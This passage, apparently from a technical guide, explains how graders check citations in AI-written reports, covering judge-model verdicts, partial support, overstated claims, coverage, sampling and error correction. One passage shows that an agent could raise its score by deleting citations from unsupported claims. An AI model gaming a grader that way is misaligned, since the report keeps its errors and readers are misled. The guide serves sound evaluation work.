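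In Naboulsi's study, the judge model re-examined 6,852 citations and called 188 of them (2.74%) unverifiable. In 45 of those cases (23.9%), its explanation mentioned an access barrier, such as a blocked request, a cookie wall or a page that would not load. This count is a minimum, because it comes from a keyword search of the explanations, which would miss barriers that the judge model didn't mention. Medical citations were unverifiable more often than academic ones (3.6% against 2.1%), probably because more of them led to publishers that restrict access.

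The 2.74% would be a poor estimate for most graders because it covers only citations that a database had already matched. Among the 31,980 citations without a confirmed match, the same judge model returned "unverifiable" for about 14%. The model also had an easier task than checking whether a source supports a claim. Naboulsi told it to decide only whether the cited work existed, and a search result or a publisher's summary page is often enough for that. Checking support may require reading a paragraph deep inside the paper, so a paywall should block it far more often.

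Dropping unverifiable citations can also affect some subjects much more than others. Naboulsi's main analysis excluded answers whose citations were all unverifiable, and a second analysis counted those citations as fabricated. The choice hardly changed the overall results, because it affected fewer than 1% of answers. Among answers with citations, however, the exclusion removed 3.9% of legal answers and only 0.03% of academic ones.

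A second attempt may resolve some of the citations that a judge model first called unverifiable. Naboulsi reran the judge model on 500 citations from two stretches of the original run. In one stretch, it had called 33 citations unverifiable, and on the second attempt it called 14 of them real and 14 fabricated, leaving 5 unresolved. In the other stretch, it called 29 of the 46 unverifiable citations fabricated and only 2 real. These new verdicts aren't certain either, but they suggest that unresolved citations are neither mostly real nor mostly fabricated, so a grader can't safely assume either.

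### Reconstructing a paywalled source

Sometimes a grader can learn what a paywalled paper contains from other papers that cite it. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first looks for the publisher's text or a free copy. If it finds neither, it collects freely available papers that cite the source and uses a language model to extract what each one attributes to it. The system then groups similar statements, summarizes each group, and compares the summaries with the claim being checked.

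Each group j casts a vote vⱼ, which is +1 if its summary supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts the claim and 0 if it does neither. The group's weight γⱼ depends on how often other papers cite its members and on how influential their journals are, and the weights add up to 1. The result is

V = v₁γ₁ + v₂γ₂ + … + vₖγₖ

The system accepts the citation if V is above 0.3 and rejects it if V is below −0.3. Anything in between is undecidable, as is any source with fewer than six usable papers citing it.

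For example, a report might cite a paywalled study for the claim that steel bridges need repainting every five years. If papers with 70% of the weight report that the study found an interval of fifteen years, and the others discuss only its methods, then V = −1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = −0.7, and the system rejects the citation without reading the study.

The researchers tested this on 3,810 planted miscitations whose sources they withheld. The system built on GPT-5 solved 80.3% of the cases, compared with 36.2% for GPT-5 with web search. With GPT-4o, the figures were 66.5% and 22.1%. The search-based versions often found incomplete fragments or other versions of a paper and overinterpreted them.

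These results are impressive, but the test favored the system in several ways. A case counted as solved if any one of three attempts gave the right verdict and the right explanation. The scored cases were all miscitations, so the test didn't measure how often the system rejects a correct citation. It also left out subtle errors that nobody could judge without the full source. And each source was the most cited recent article in a leading journal, so many other papers discussed it. A new or obscure paper may not have six other papers discussing it, and a page on a city's website will usually have none.

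A more basic limit is that the method shows only what other authors say about a source, and they may have copied the same mistake from one another. Li, Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the risk that the weights favor prestigious journals. A grader that uses such evidence should label it as indirect, so that nobody mistakes it for a reading of the source.

### Judge models that see no source at all

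Some graders give the judge model the report and ask how well its citations support it, without trying to obtain the sources. Ahmed and colleagues tested what such a score measures.

GPT-4.1 wrote 108 clinical answers. It had no sources for a third of them, the text of guidelines and abstracts for another third, and the researchers' knowledge graph for the rest. Only the knowledge-graph answers contained citations that could be traced to a relevant paper. Three judge models rated every answer's verifiability from 1 to 5, first from the text alone and later with an audit that listed which PubMed identifiers existed, the titles of the papers, and whether the papers were relevant.

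| Material given to GPT-4.1 | Rating from the text alone | Rating with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| Guidelines and abstracts | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| Knowledge graph | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Without the audit, the judge models gave high ratings to answers that nobody could verify. They had no evidence about the references, so they could rate only how well referenced an answer seemed. Confident medical prose with specific details apparently seemed well referenced even when it contained almost no identifiers. The judge models also didn't agree with one another about individual answers. Their agreement was −0.09 without the audit and 0.89 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

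Some of this contrast follows from the design. The guideline texts came without PubMed identifiers, so GPT-4.1 had none to copy, and the audit largely showed the judge models which answers deserved a low rating. The high ratings in the first round are more useful because they came before the judge models had the audit. Three neurologists who didn't know which system had written each answer were more skeptical, with average ratings of 2.35 to 3.03 for the answers without sources and 3.69 to 4.00 for those from the knowledge graph.

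The judge models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, all well behind current models. A stronger model might detect that an answer has no citations. But even a strong model can't determine from the answer alone whether a cited paper supports it, unless the model learned the paper's contents in training.

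## How a judge model decides whether a source supports a claim

A judge model can return the wrong verdict even when it has the right page. Its accuracy depends largely on what else it receives, which verdicts it can choose from, and how it treats a source that supports only part of a claim.

### Inputs and possible verdicts

The judge model receives at least the claim, some text from the source, and instructions. *Is this Citation on Point?*, which tests models on legal citations, also supplies the paragraph around each citation so that the model can identify which statement the cited case must support. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) supply up to eight passages together, which lets the model combine them. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell the model to use only the cited passage. Without such a rule, a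 judge model could accept a claim that it learned in training but that the passage doesn't contain.

The bridge sentence, with its opening year of 1962 and traffic of 48,000 vehicles a day, could get any of four verdicts, depending on the source:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the cited page contains |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | The source states or implies every part of the claim | Both the year and the traffic figure |
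| Partial support | The source supports some parts and not others | The year, but nothing about traffic |
| No support | The source doesn't address the claim | Only the name of the bridge's architect |
| Contradicted | The source is incompatible with the claim | A traffic figure of 18,000 |

Some graders merge these verdicts. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* uses only 1 and 0, so a contradicted claim gets the same verdict as one that the source never mentions. Others divide them further. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds "out of scope" for a source that doesn't legally apply, such as one from another jurisdiction, and "unsettled" for valid sources that conflict. The distinctions matter to whoever repairs the report, because a contradicted claim needs a correction, while one that the source never mentions may only need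 a different source.

### What happens to partial support

If a source only partially supports a claim, at least one part of the claim lacks support, so the number of errors that pass depends on whether the grader accepts partial support. In the *OpenBioRQ* results for DeepSeek-V4, a grader that requires full support would pass 41% of the real citations, while one that also accepts partial support would pass 87%, using the same verdicts from the judge model.

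A common compromise is to give half credit to a claim that its source partly supports. In the public evaluation described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Half credit lowers the total score without rejecting any particular claim, and a later step can still count partial support as a pass. The prompt in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* specifies a score of 0 or 1, but some models returned 0.5, and the analysis counts every score of at least 0.5 as a pass.

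Even a single benchmark can treat partial support in two ways. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that answer scientific questions with cited reports. Its citation precision counts citations that support a claim fully or partly, while its citation recall counts only fully supported claims. A citation to a page that confirmed the bridge's opening year but had no traffic figure would therefore count toward precision and not recall. The benchmark also gives half credit when only a source's title is available, so a score of 0.5 there can mean the judge model lacked the evidence.

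Judge models don't always apply a middle verdict such as "partial" consistently. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judge models assess whether responses follow instructions, suggests that some models distinguish "yes", "partial" and "no" so inconsistently that random variation can change the label.

Splitting sentences into single facts avoids many verdicts of partial support. For example, if a sentence gives an opening year and a traffic figure, the judge model can assess each separately. Splitting doesn't help when a claim contains only one fact but states it more strongly than the source does.

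### When a claim is stronger than its source

Wang and colleagues describe five ways in which a claim can exceed a relevant source. The examples here are invented:

| What changes | How the claim exceeds the source | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | An association becomes a cause or a proof | Accidents fell after the city lowered the speed limit. | The lower speed limit reduced accidents. |
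| Modality | A possibility becomes a certainty | The bridge may need a new deck by 2030. | The bridge will need a new deck by 2030. |
| Scope | A finding about one group becomes general | The barriers reduced noise for ground-floor residents. | The barriers reduced noise for residents. |
| Time | A dated fact becomes a current one | In 2019, it was the city's busiest bridge. | It is the city's busiest bridge. |
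| Number | A range or estimate becomes an exact figure | Repairs will cost $2 million to $5 million. | Repairs will cost $5 million. |

All five claims would pass a relevance check. Some of them might even be true, but the source doesn't establish them.

ForceBench, the test that Wang and colleagues built, contains 229 pairs of claims, and the main results come from 198 of them. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within what the passage supports and the other exceeds it in one of the five ways. In a real pair from the test, the passage puts Ebola's reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects, at around 1.5 to 2.0. The stronger claim gives it as 2.0. The judge model scores each claim separately, and it violates the correct order if the stronger claim scores at least as high:

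violation rate = (pairs where score of stronger claim ≥ score of supported claim) ÷ (all pairs)

The test used four judge models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. They violated the order 47.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt about whether the passage supports the claim. The rate fell to 24.5% when the prompt was instead about whether the claim went further than the passage.

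The improvement apparently didn't come from the list of five categories, since a prompt that omitted the list but kept the stricter question also produced a rate of 24.5%. A control prompt that directed the models to irrelevant qualities, such as fluency and the source's authority, produced 50.9%. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by changing one question.

Under the ordinary prompt, changes of relation were the easiest to detect, probably because they often replace an obvious word. Changes in numbers, dates and certainty were harder.

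ForceBench's violation rate includes both false passes, where a judge model accepts both claims, and false fails, where it rejects both, so it isn't a false-pass rate. Wang and colleagues chose passages with clear limits that a claim could exceed, and they present the results as a stress test rather than an estimate of how common such errors are.

However, 47.2% may understate how often a grader that accepts partial support would fail. Under the ordinary prompt, a pair counts as correctly ordered even if the supported claim gets full support and the stronger one gets partial support. The average gap between the two scores was only 0.333. If nearly all the violations were ties, about three quarters of the correctly ordered pairs had a gap of just half a point, most likely between full and partial support. A grader that accepts partial support would also accept the stronger claim in those pairs.

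### How judge models compare with people

Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers in language processing and AI to check 80 claims from generated reports against excerpts from the cited sources. A claim counted as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it. The benchmark's judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the same verdict as these researchers on full support for 69% of claims. On whether an individual citation backed its claim, agreement was 75%.

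In 85% of the disagreements, the judge model found full support where the researcher did not. Given the 69% agreement rate, the judge model disagreed with the researcher by accepting about 26% of all claims and by rejecting about 5%. With only 80 claims, the agreement rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

Part of the gap came from unclear claims. The researchers were often confused by the claims written by Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Without those claims, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement, but removing Elicit's claims only reduced disagreement on full support from 31% to 25%. If a specialist can't work out what a claim means, a judge model should rarely label it fully supported.

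People also disagree with one another, and the study doesn't report how often two researchers agreed on the same claim. For comparison, in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people who labeled the same 49 claims agreed on 87.8% of them. Some of the 31% disagreement could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people, but that wouldn't explain why the disagreements leaned so heavily towards leniency.

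*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) also found that human assessors tended to choose "no support" where GPT-4o chose "partial support", so GPT-4o gave higher scores overall.

Other judge models are stricter than people. In the audit of multimodal search, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a criterion for overstatement more strictly. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient.

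*Verifiable by Construction* compared its judge model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with two annotators on 70 claims, each paired with its quotations. The model agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%. In every disagreement, the model rated the claim as less supported than the annotator did, and both annotators agreed with all 30 of its full-support verdicts.

The task was easier than checking a claim against a long web page, because the judge model had a specific quotation to read.

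### Why F1 hides the direction of error

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compared eight judge models on 624 claims, each paired with a citation. Each model made 1,248 decisions, judging for every pair whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. A human reviewer checked all the reference labels. The researchers had deliberately introduced many errors, and only 18.4% of the claims, about 115, had factual support.

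The benchmark's main measure for each model is F1. For accepted claims, it is

F1 = 2 × correct passes ÷ (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails)

On factual support, F1 ranged from 0.649 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.72) for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 (0.68 to 0.82) for Claude Opus 4.6. The intervals of all eight models overlap, so the benchmark can't establish which is best. Price was also a poor predictor of F1, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

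The formula adds false passes and false fails together, so replacing ten of one with ten of the other leaves F1 unchanged. Two of the models show how much this can conceal. Their published F1 scores and false-fail rates imply roughly these counts:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims accepted | 94 | 61 |
| Supported claims rejected (false fails) | 21 | 54 |
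| Unsupported claims accepted (false passes) | 71 | 12 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 438 | 497 |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had nearly the same F1 score but made different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini accepted about six times as many unsupported claims as GPT-OSS-120B, which rejected nearly half of the supported ones. A developer who knows both error rates can choose between the models and partly correct an overall score for the judge model's mistakes.

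The researchers conclude that the main problem in judging factual support is the rejection of good citations. GPT-OSS-120B's results fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.4-mini made more than three times as many false passes as false fails. Its false-pass rate was lower than its false-fail rate (about 14% versus 18%), but false passes were more numerous because the benchmark contained far more unsupported claims than supported ones.

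All the claims came from a single report written for the test, so the error rates may differ for other reports. Difficult cases remain a problem for every model. When the six models that helped produce the reference labels disagreed about factual support, each matched the reviewer's final label in only 43% to 67% of cases.

### The right case and the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* tests whether a judge model can reject a source that is closely related to the claim. It takes real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and alters some of them. The easy alterations point to an unrelated case, while the hard ones point to the wrong page of the right case and give the model the text of that page.

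The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. A few of the missed errors may therefore be citations that still supported the claim, but these can't explain most of the gap between wrong cases and wrong pages.

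One altered citation concerns a legal doctrine that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the page supplied to the model discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and attributed to the page a sentence about context that isn't there. For about two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" containing text that it didn't contain.

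Many of the claims included a direct quotation. In 92% of the quoted claims that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quotation did not appear on the page, so a simple text search could have caught the error.

A second prompt told the models to look for the quoted words and to decide whether this particular page supported the claim. It caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations, as these results for court opinions show:

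| Model | Wrong pages caught, first prompt | Wrong pages caught, second prompt | Valid citations rejected, first prompt | Valid citations rejected, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

The paper concludes that the second prompt made the models more likely to reject citations in general rather than better at telling good ones from bad ones. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash reasonably well, since it rejected three times as many valid citations as before. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since that model caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and rejected only one point more of the valid citations. With the first prompt, extra reasoning also improved GPT-5.4 on both measures, raising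 the share of wrong pages it caught from 48.5% to 59.8% and lowering the share of valid citations it rejected from 15.6% to 13.1%.

### When the recorded verdict contradicts the reasoning

A judge model usually writes an explanation along with its verdict, but the grader uses only the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues found cases in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In one, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, while the retrieved passage described the holiday as honoring those contributions. The judge model correctly explained that the passage refuted the claim, but then gave "supported" as its verdict.

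The researchers' program required every "supported" verdict to have at least one supporting passage. It found none for this claim, so it changed the verdict from "supported" to "not enough information". This prevented a false pass, but the new verdict was still wrong because the evidence refuted the claim.

In the main run of 293 claims, the recorded verdict conflicted with the judge model's own assessment of the passages five times. In each case, the claim was refuted but the recorded verdict was "supported". When ten judge models evaluated the same claims with identical evidence, eight of them, including one with 122 billion parameters, produced a total of 27 such conflicts. That is about 1% of the verdicts, or two in a report with 200 claims. The passage assessments pointed to the correct verdict in only 19 of the 27 cases, so a grader shouldn't simply trust them over the recorded verdict.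 It could rerun the check or mark the claim as unresolved.

The program that reads the verdict can cause the same kind of error. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each reply for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". The first run showed 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The researchers noticed the bug because such a small model could not have been that accurate, but they could easily have missed a bug that affected only a few verdicts.

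Checking whether a judge model's explanation matches its verdict catches only some mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, examined verdicts that disagreed with human labels. In 65.8% of these cases, the explanation implied the same wrong verdict the model had recorded, so this check would miss the error.

Repeating the check can expose some unstable verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues sent identical requests for all 293 claims to the same model a second time, and 20 verdicts changed, even with settings meant to remove randomness.

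### The cost of strictness

A strict judge model reduces false passes, but somebody has to deal with the correct claims it rejects. Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 160 have support and 40 don't, and the two judge models compared above make errors at the same rates as in the benchmark:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 6 | 1 |
| False fails | 29 | 75 |
| All rejected claims | 64 | 114 |

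With GPT-OSS-120B, a person who rereads every rejected claim would have to read 50 more claims, but there would be about five fewer false passes. The extra reading could well be worthwhile for a medical report but excessive for a list of restaurants.

Extra rules can also make a grader stricter without making it more accurate. Pavlíček and colleagues' program changed a verdict to "not enough information" whenever the judge model's reply failed one of several checks. On 100 real-world claims, these checks reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The most harmful check searched for reporting words such as "said" or "declared" and, if it found one, tested whether the evidence established who had made the statement. A claim about government revenue triggered this check by mistake because it used "states" as a noun.

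The requirement for a supporting passage, which caught the Labor Day error, also made the program reject two correct verdicts. In both cases, two passages together proved the claim, but the judge model marked each one as partial support, so no single passage met the requirement.

The judge model could be too strict about what a source implies. In some cases, it returned "not enough information" when it could have calculated a percentage from two counts it had. Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, a source supports what follows from it as well as what it states outright, so these were false fails.

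A strict judge is easiest to justify when a person reviews the claims it rejects and can restore the correct ones. If a program automatically deleted every claim that GPT-OSS-120B rejected, the 200-claim report would lose 75 supported claims.

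## How verdicts become a score and what the score hides

Once the judge model returns its verdicts, the grader reduces them to one or two numbers. The same verdicts can give very different numbers, depending on what the grader counts and what it divides by.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Most scores for cited reports are versions of the citation recall and citation precision used in ALCE. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, a paper about a system that writes illustrated technical reports, apply both to single claims instead of whole sentences. Suppose a report has N claims, and let fᵢ be 1 if the sources cited for claim i together support it, and 0 if they don't. Then

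citation recall = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) ÷ N

citation precision = (citations that contribute to a supported claim) ÷ (all citations)

A citation contributes if its source supports the claim alone, or if the other sources don't support the claim without it. Suppose a report cites the city's page, a newspaper and a tourist website for the year the Orrin Bridge opened, and only the tourist website doesn't mention the year. The claim counts fully towards recall, but only two of its three citations count towards precision.

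Neither formula accounts for the grader's coverage:

coverage = (claims with a verdict on support) ÷ (all claims)

A grader that leaves uncited claims out of N can raise recall when the report hasn't changed. Motetti and colleagues give Wyvern's reports a recall of 73.79% over all claims and 94.64% without the uncited ones, which implies that roughly 22% of the claims had no citation. A reader who saw only the higher figure would think about one claim in twenty lacked support, when about one in four did.

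### Comparing every statement with every source

Precision and recall consider only the sources that a claim cites. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, also look for support in the other sources that a report lists. Their grader builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the factual support matrix is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Two scores follow:

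citation accuracy = (cells that are 1 in both matrices) ÷ (cells that are 1 in the citation matrix)

citation thoroughness = (cells that are 1 in both matrices) ÷ (cells that are 1 in the support matrix)

The paper's worked example has seven citations, of which four are accurate, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix contains ten 1s, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. If four sources confirm a fact, a report that cites one of them scores only 1/4 for that fact. One good source may be all the reader needs, so low thoroughness isn't necessarily a fault.

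The grader also counts relevant statements that no listed source supports, and the example has one such statement out of six. The three wrong citations belong to that statement and to another, which is supported by a source it doesn't cite. A reader who followed the citations would therefore fail to confirm two statements, although the score counts only one as unsupported.

When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested public systems in August 2025, Perplexity's deep research agent had a citation accuracy of 58%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The agent made only about one citation for every five statements, so its citation accuracy covered a small part of each answer.

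The exact figures may be unreliable. They imply that Perplexity's agent gives three or four accurate citations per answer but almost no supported relevant statements, so most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the grader classified as irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. It mentions about 80,000 support verdicts, although complete matrices for GPT-5's deep research agent alone would require nearly 800,000. On 100 checks, the judge model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels.

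### When a source supports half a sentence

Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, ask systems to write the related-work section of a scientific paper from its abstract. Their grader uses a lenient rule for citations and a strict one for sentences:

- A citation counts as precise if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence.
- A sentence counts as covered only if its sources support every claim in it.

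Patel and colleagues call the average of the sentence scores "claim coverage", but it is a form of recall and doesn't measure how many claims the grader checked. As in ScholarQA-CS2, a citation that supports only half of the bridge sentence counts towards precision, but the sentence doesn't count as covered.

The sentence rule is generous in another way. The grader accepts support from sources cited one sentence before or after, and it treats the abstract as if every sentence cited it. The two scores can therefore differ in either direction:

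| System | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 39.9% | 13.8% |
| Search agent with Claude Opus 4 | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| STORM with Llama 4 | 23.8% | 58.6% |
| OpenScholar with Llama 4 | 1.0% | 13.8% |

OpenAI's system and OpenScholar have the same claim coverage, but probably for different reasons. Only 1% of OpenScholar's citations supported any part of the sentences they were attached to, so most of its covered sentences presumably repeated the abstract.

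Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, show that even the choice of average can change a ranking. Their judge model gives each pair of a claim and a source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They report the average score and the share of pairs with full support. Since the average equals the share with full support minus the share with none, the two figures also reveal the rest:

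| System | Average score | Full support | Partial support (derived) | No support (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's system scores highest on full support, and Qwen's has the highest average. Gemini's has the fewest citations that don't support their claims at all, but it comes last on full support. Which system is best depends on how much harm a partly supported claim does, which the scores don't measure. Uncited claims don't count toward either score.

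### A report with 40 claims

An invented report shows how these choices combine. It contains 40 claims:

| Claims | Number | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, with a readable source | 24 | 22 supported, 2 unsupported |
| Cited, with an unreadable source | 6 | None |
| Uncited | 10 | None |

The grader checks 24 of the report's 40 claims, a coverage of 60%, and finds 22 of them supported. It divides the supported claims by the checked ones and reports a score of 92%, though it has verified only 22 of the 40 claims, or 55%.

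If the verdicts are right, and the supported claims are true and the two unsupported ones false, then the share of correct claims in the whole report is between 55%, if all 16 unchecked claims are wrong, and 95%, if they are all right. The reported 92% is near the top of that range and would be accurate for the whole report only if about 15 of the 16 unchecked claims were right.

If 3 of the 6 claims with unreadable sources and 4 of the 10 uncited claims are wrong, 31 of the report's 40 claims are correct, or 78%. The grader has found two of the nine errors.

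Deleting citations can improve the score. If the agent removed the citations from the two unsupported claims, the grader would no longer check them and would score the report 22/22 (100%). The report would still contain the same errors, and coverage would fall to 55%.

### What a sample can establish

A random sample of claims gives a good estimate of an average. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* sampled sentences from 20 tasks done by Nvidia's AI-Q system and found mistakes in 30.9% of 193 sentences by the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report. The margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points if the sentences are independent, and somewhat more if mistakes cluster within reports. The researcher agent, which writes notes for the orchestrator, made mistakes in 70.8% of 200 sentences. The samples are easily large enough to show that the researcher was less reliable.

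They are too small to clear any one report. Suppose 3 of the 40 claims in a report are wrong and the grader checks 10 at random. The probability that it misses all three errors is the number of ways to choose 10 claims from the 37 correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 10 from all 40:

C(37,10) ÷ C(40,10) = (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) = 41%

If three of a report's 40 claims are wrong, a grader that picks claims at random must check 25 to bring its chance of missing every error below 5%. Even then, it has only a 23% chance of finding all three. If only one claim is wrong, it must check 39 to meet the same 5% threshold. Longer reports also need more checks. With three errors among 200 claims, the grader would need to check 126.

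These figures hold only if the judge model detects every error in the claims it checks. If it misses half of them at random, then even a grader that checks all 40 claims has a 12.5% chance of accepting all three wrong ones.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* tested the sentences of final reports and traced each failure back through the agents, rather than relying on the sampled rates. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports started with the orchestrator, although its mistake rate was less than half the researcher agent's. An agent's average mistake rate couldn't have shown this, because it includes mistakes that never reach the final report.

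Even the fuller check excluded tables and dropped cases in which it couldn't extract valid supporting passages. Its verdicts matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

### Averages and the all-claims rule

An average usually gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong drug dose costs a report as much as a wrong publication year.

Averaging scores across reports can also hide how many citations lack support. Suppose one report has 5 citations, all supported, and another has 100, 50 of them supported. The average of the two report scores is 75%, but only 55 of the 105 citations, or 52%, are supported. Du and colleagues' FACT averages over tasks this way.

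The strict alternative is to pass a report only if every claim is right. Passing is much harder than a high average suggests. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and the claims are independent, a report with 40 claims passes with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. With 200 claims, the probability is about 2%. Errors in real reports probably cluster, since one misread source can spoil several claims, so more reports may be error-free than this calculation implies.

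An all-claims rule also makes false fails more common. A judge model that wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims would accept every claim in a flawless 40-claim report only 13% of the time, so someone would have to review the rejected claims before the report fails.

### Correcting for the judge model's errors

If a developer knows how often the judge model makes each kind of mistake, the average can be corrected. The true-pass rate is the share of correct claims that the judge model accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong claims that it accepts. The pass rate that the grader observes is a mixture of the two:

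observed pass rate = true share × true-pass rate + (1 − true share) × false-pass rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. Suppose a judge model accepts 34 of 40 claims, or 85%, and has a false-pass rate of 50% and a true-pass rate of 95%. The share that should have passed is then (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50), or 78%.

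With these error rates, the raw score is too high when fewer than about 91% of the claims are correct. Above that, the judge model rejects more correct claims than it accepts wrong ones, so the raw score is too low.

A developer has to estimate the error rates from claims that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval that accounts for this. If the error rates in the example were estimated from 100 claims labeled correct and 100 labeled wrong, the interval for the true share runs from about 45% to nearly 100%. The formula treats the 40 claims as a sample of the agent's work, so the interval for this particular report would be somewhat narrower. With the same pass rate over 4,000 claims, the interval would still run from about 69% to 89%, and only more labeled claims would narrow it much further.

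The correction works poorly with a weak judge model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures the judge model's quality by the formula's denominator, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. This difference is 1 for a perfect judge model and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong claims equally often. In the example it is 0.45, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 2.2 points in the corrected share.

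Borrowing error rates measured on another agent is also risky. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid for a different set of outputs if the judge model's verdicts depend only on whether an output is right. Fiedler tested that condition on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judge model Mistral Large had a quality of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better model as worse with high confidence. In a simulation with a weak judge model, a correction with shared error rates could be less accurate than no correction.

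Citation graders probably have the same problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, for example, judge models caught citations to the wrong case much more easily than citations to the wrong page. If an agent's errors are subtler than those used to measure the judge model, the judge's real false-pass rate on that agent will be higher. With a false-pass rate of 70% instead of 50%, the same 34 accepted claims would imply that only 60% are right.

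### Anchoring the score on human labels

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated judges on cited answers from open models to measure how much the choice of judge model affects the score. The most lenient judge found about 3% of citations unsupported in the simplest setup, while the strictest found 14% to 18% unsupported across the setups. On the same outputs, the strictest judge's rate was three to six times the most lenient judge's. A rate of unsupported citations is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the judge model and the procedure.

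The researchers used human labels in three places to make the metric more trustworthy. They compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. When their system proposed a better source for a claim, they compared that source with passages that people had marked as support. They also used labeled examples to set the score below which the system flags a citation for review.

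The comparison on SciFact gave these results:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

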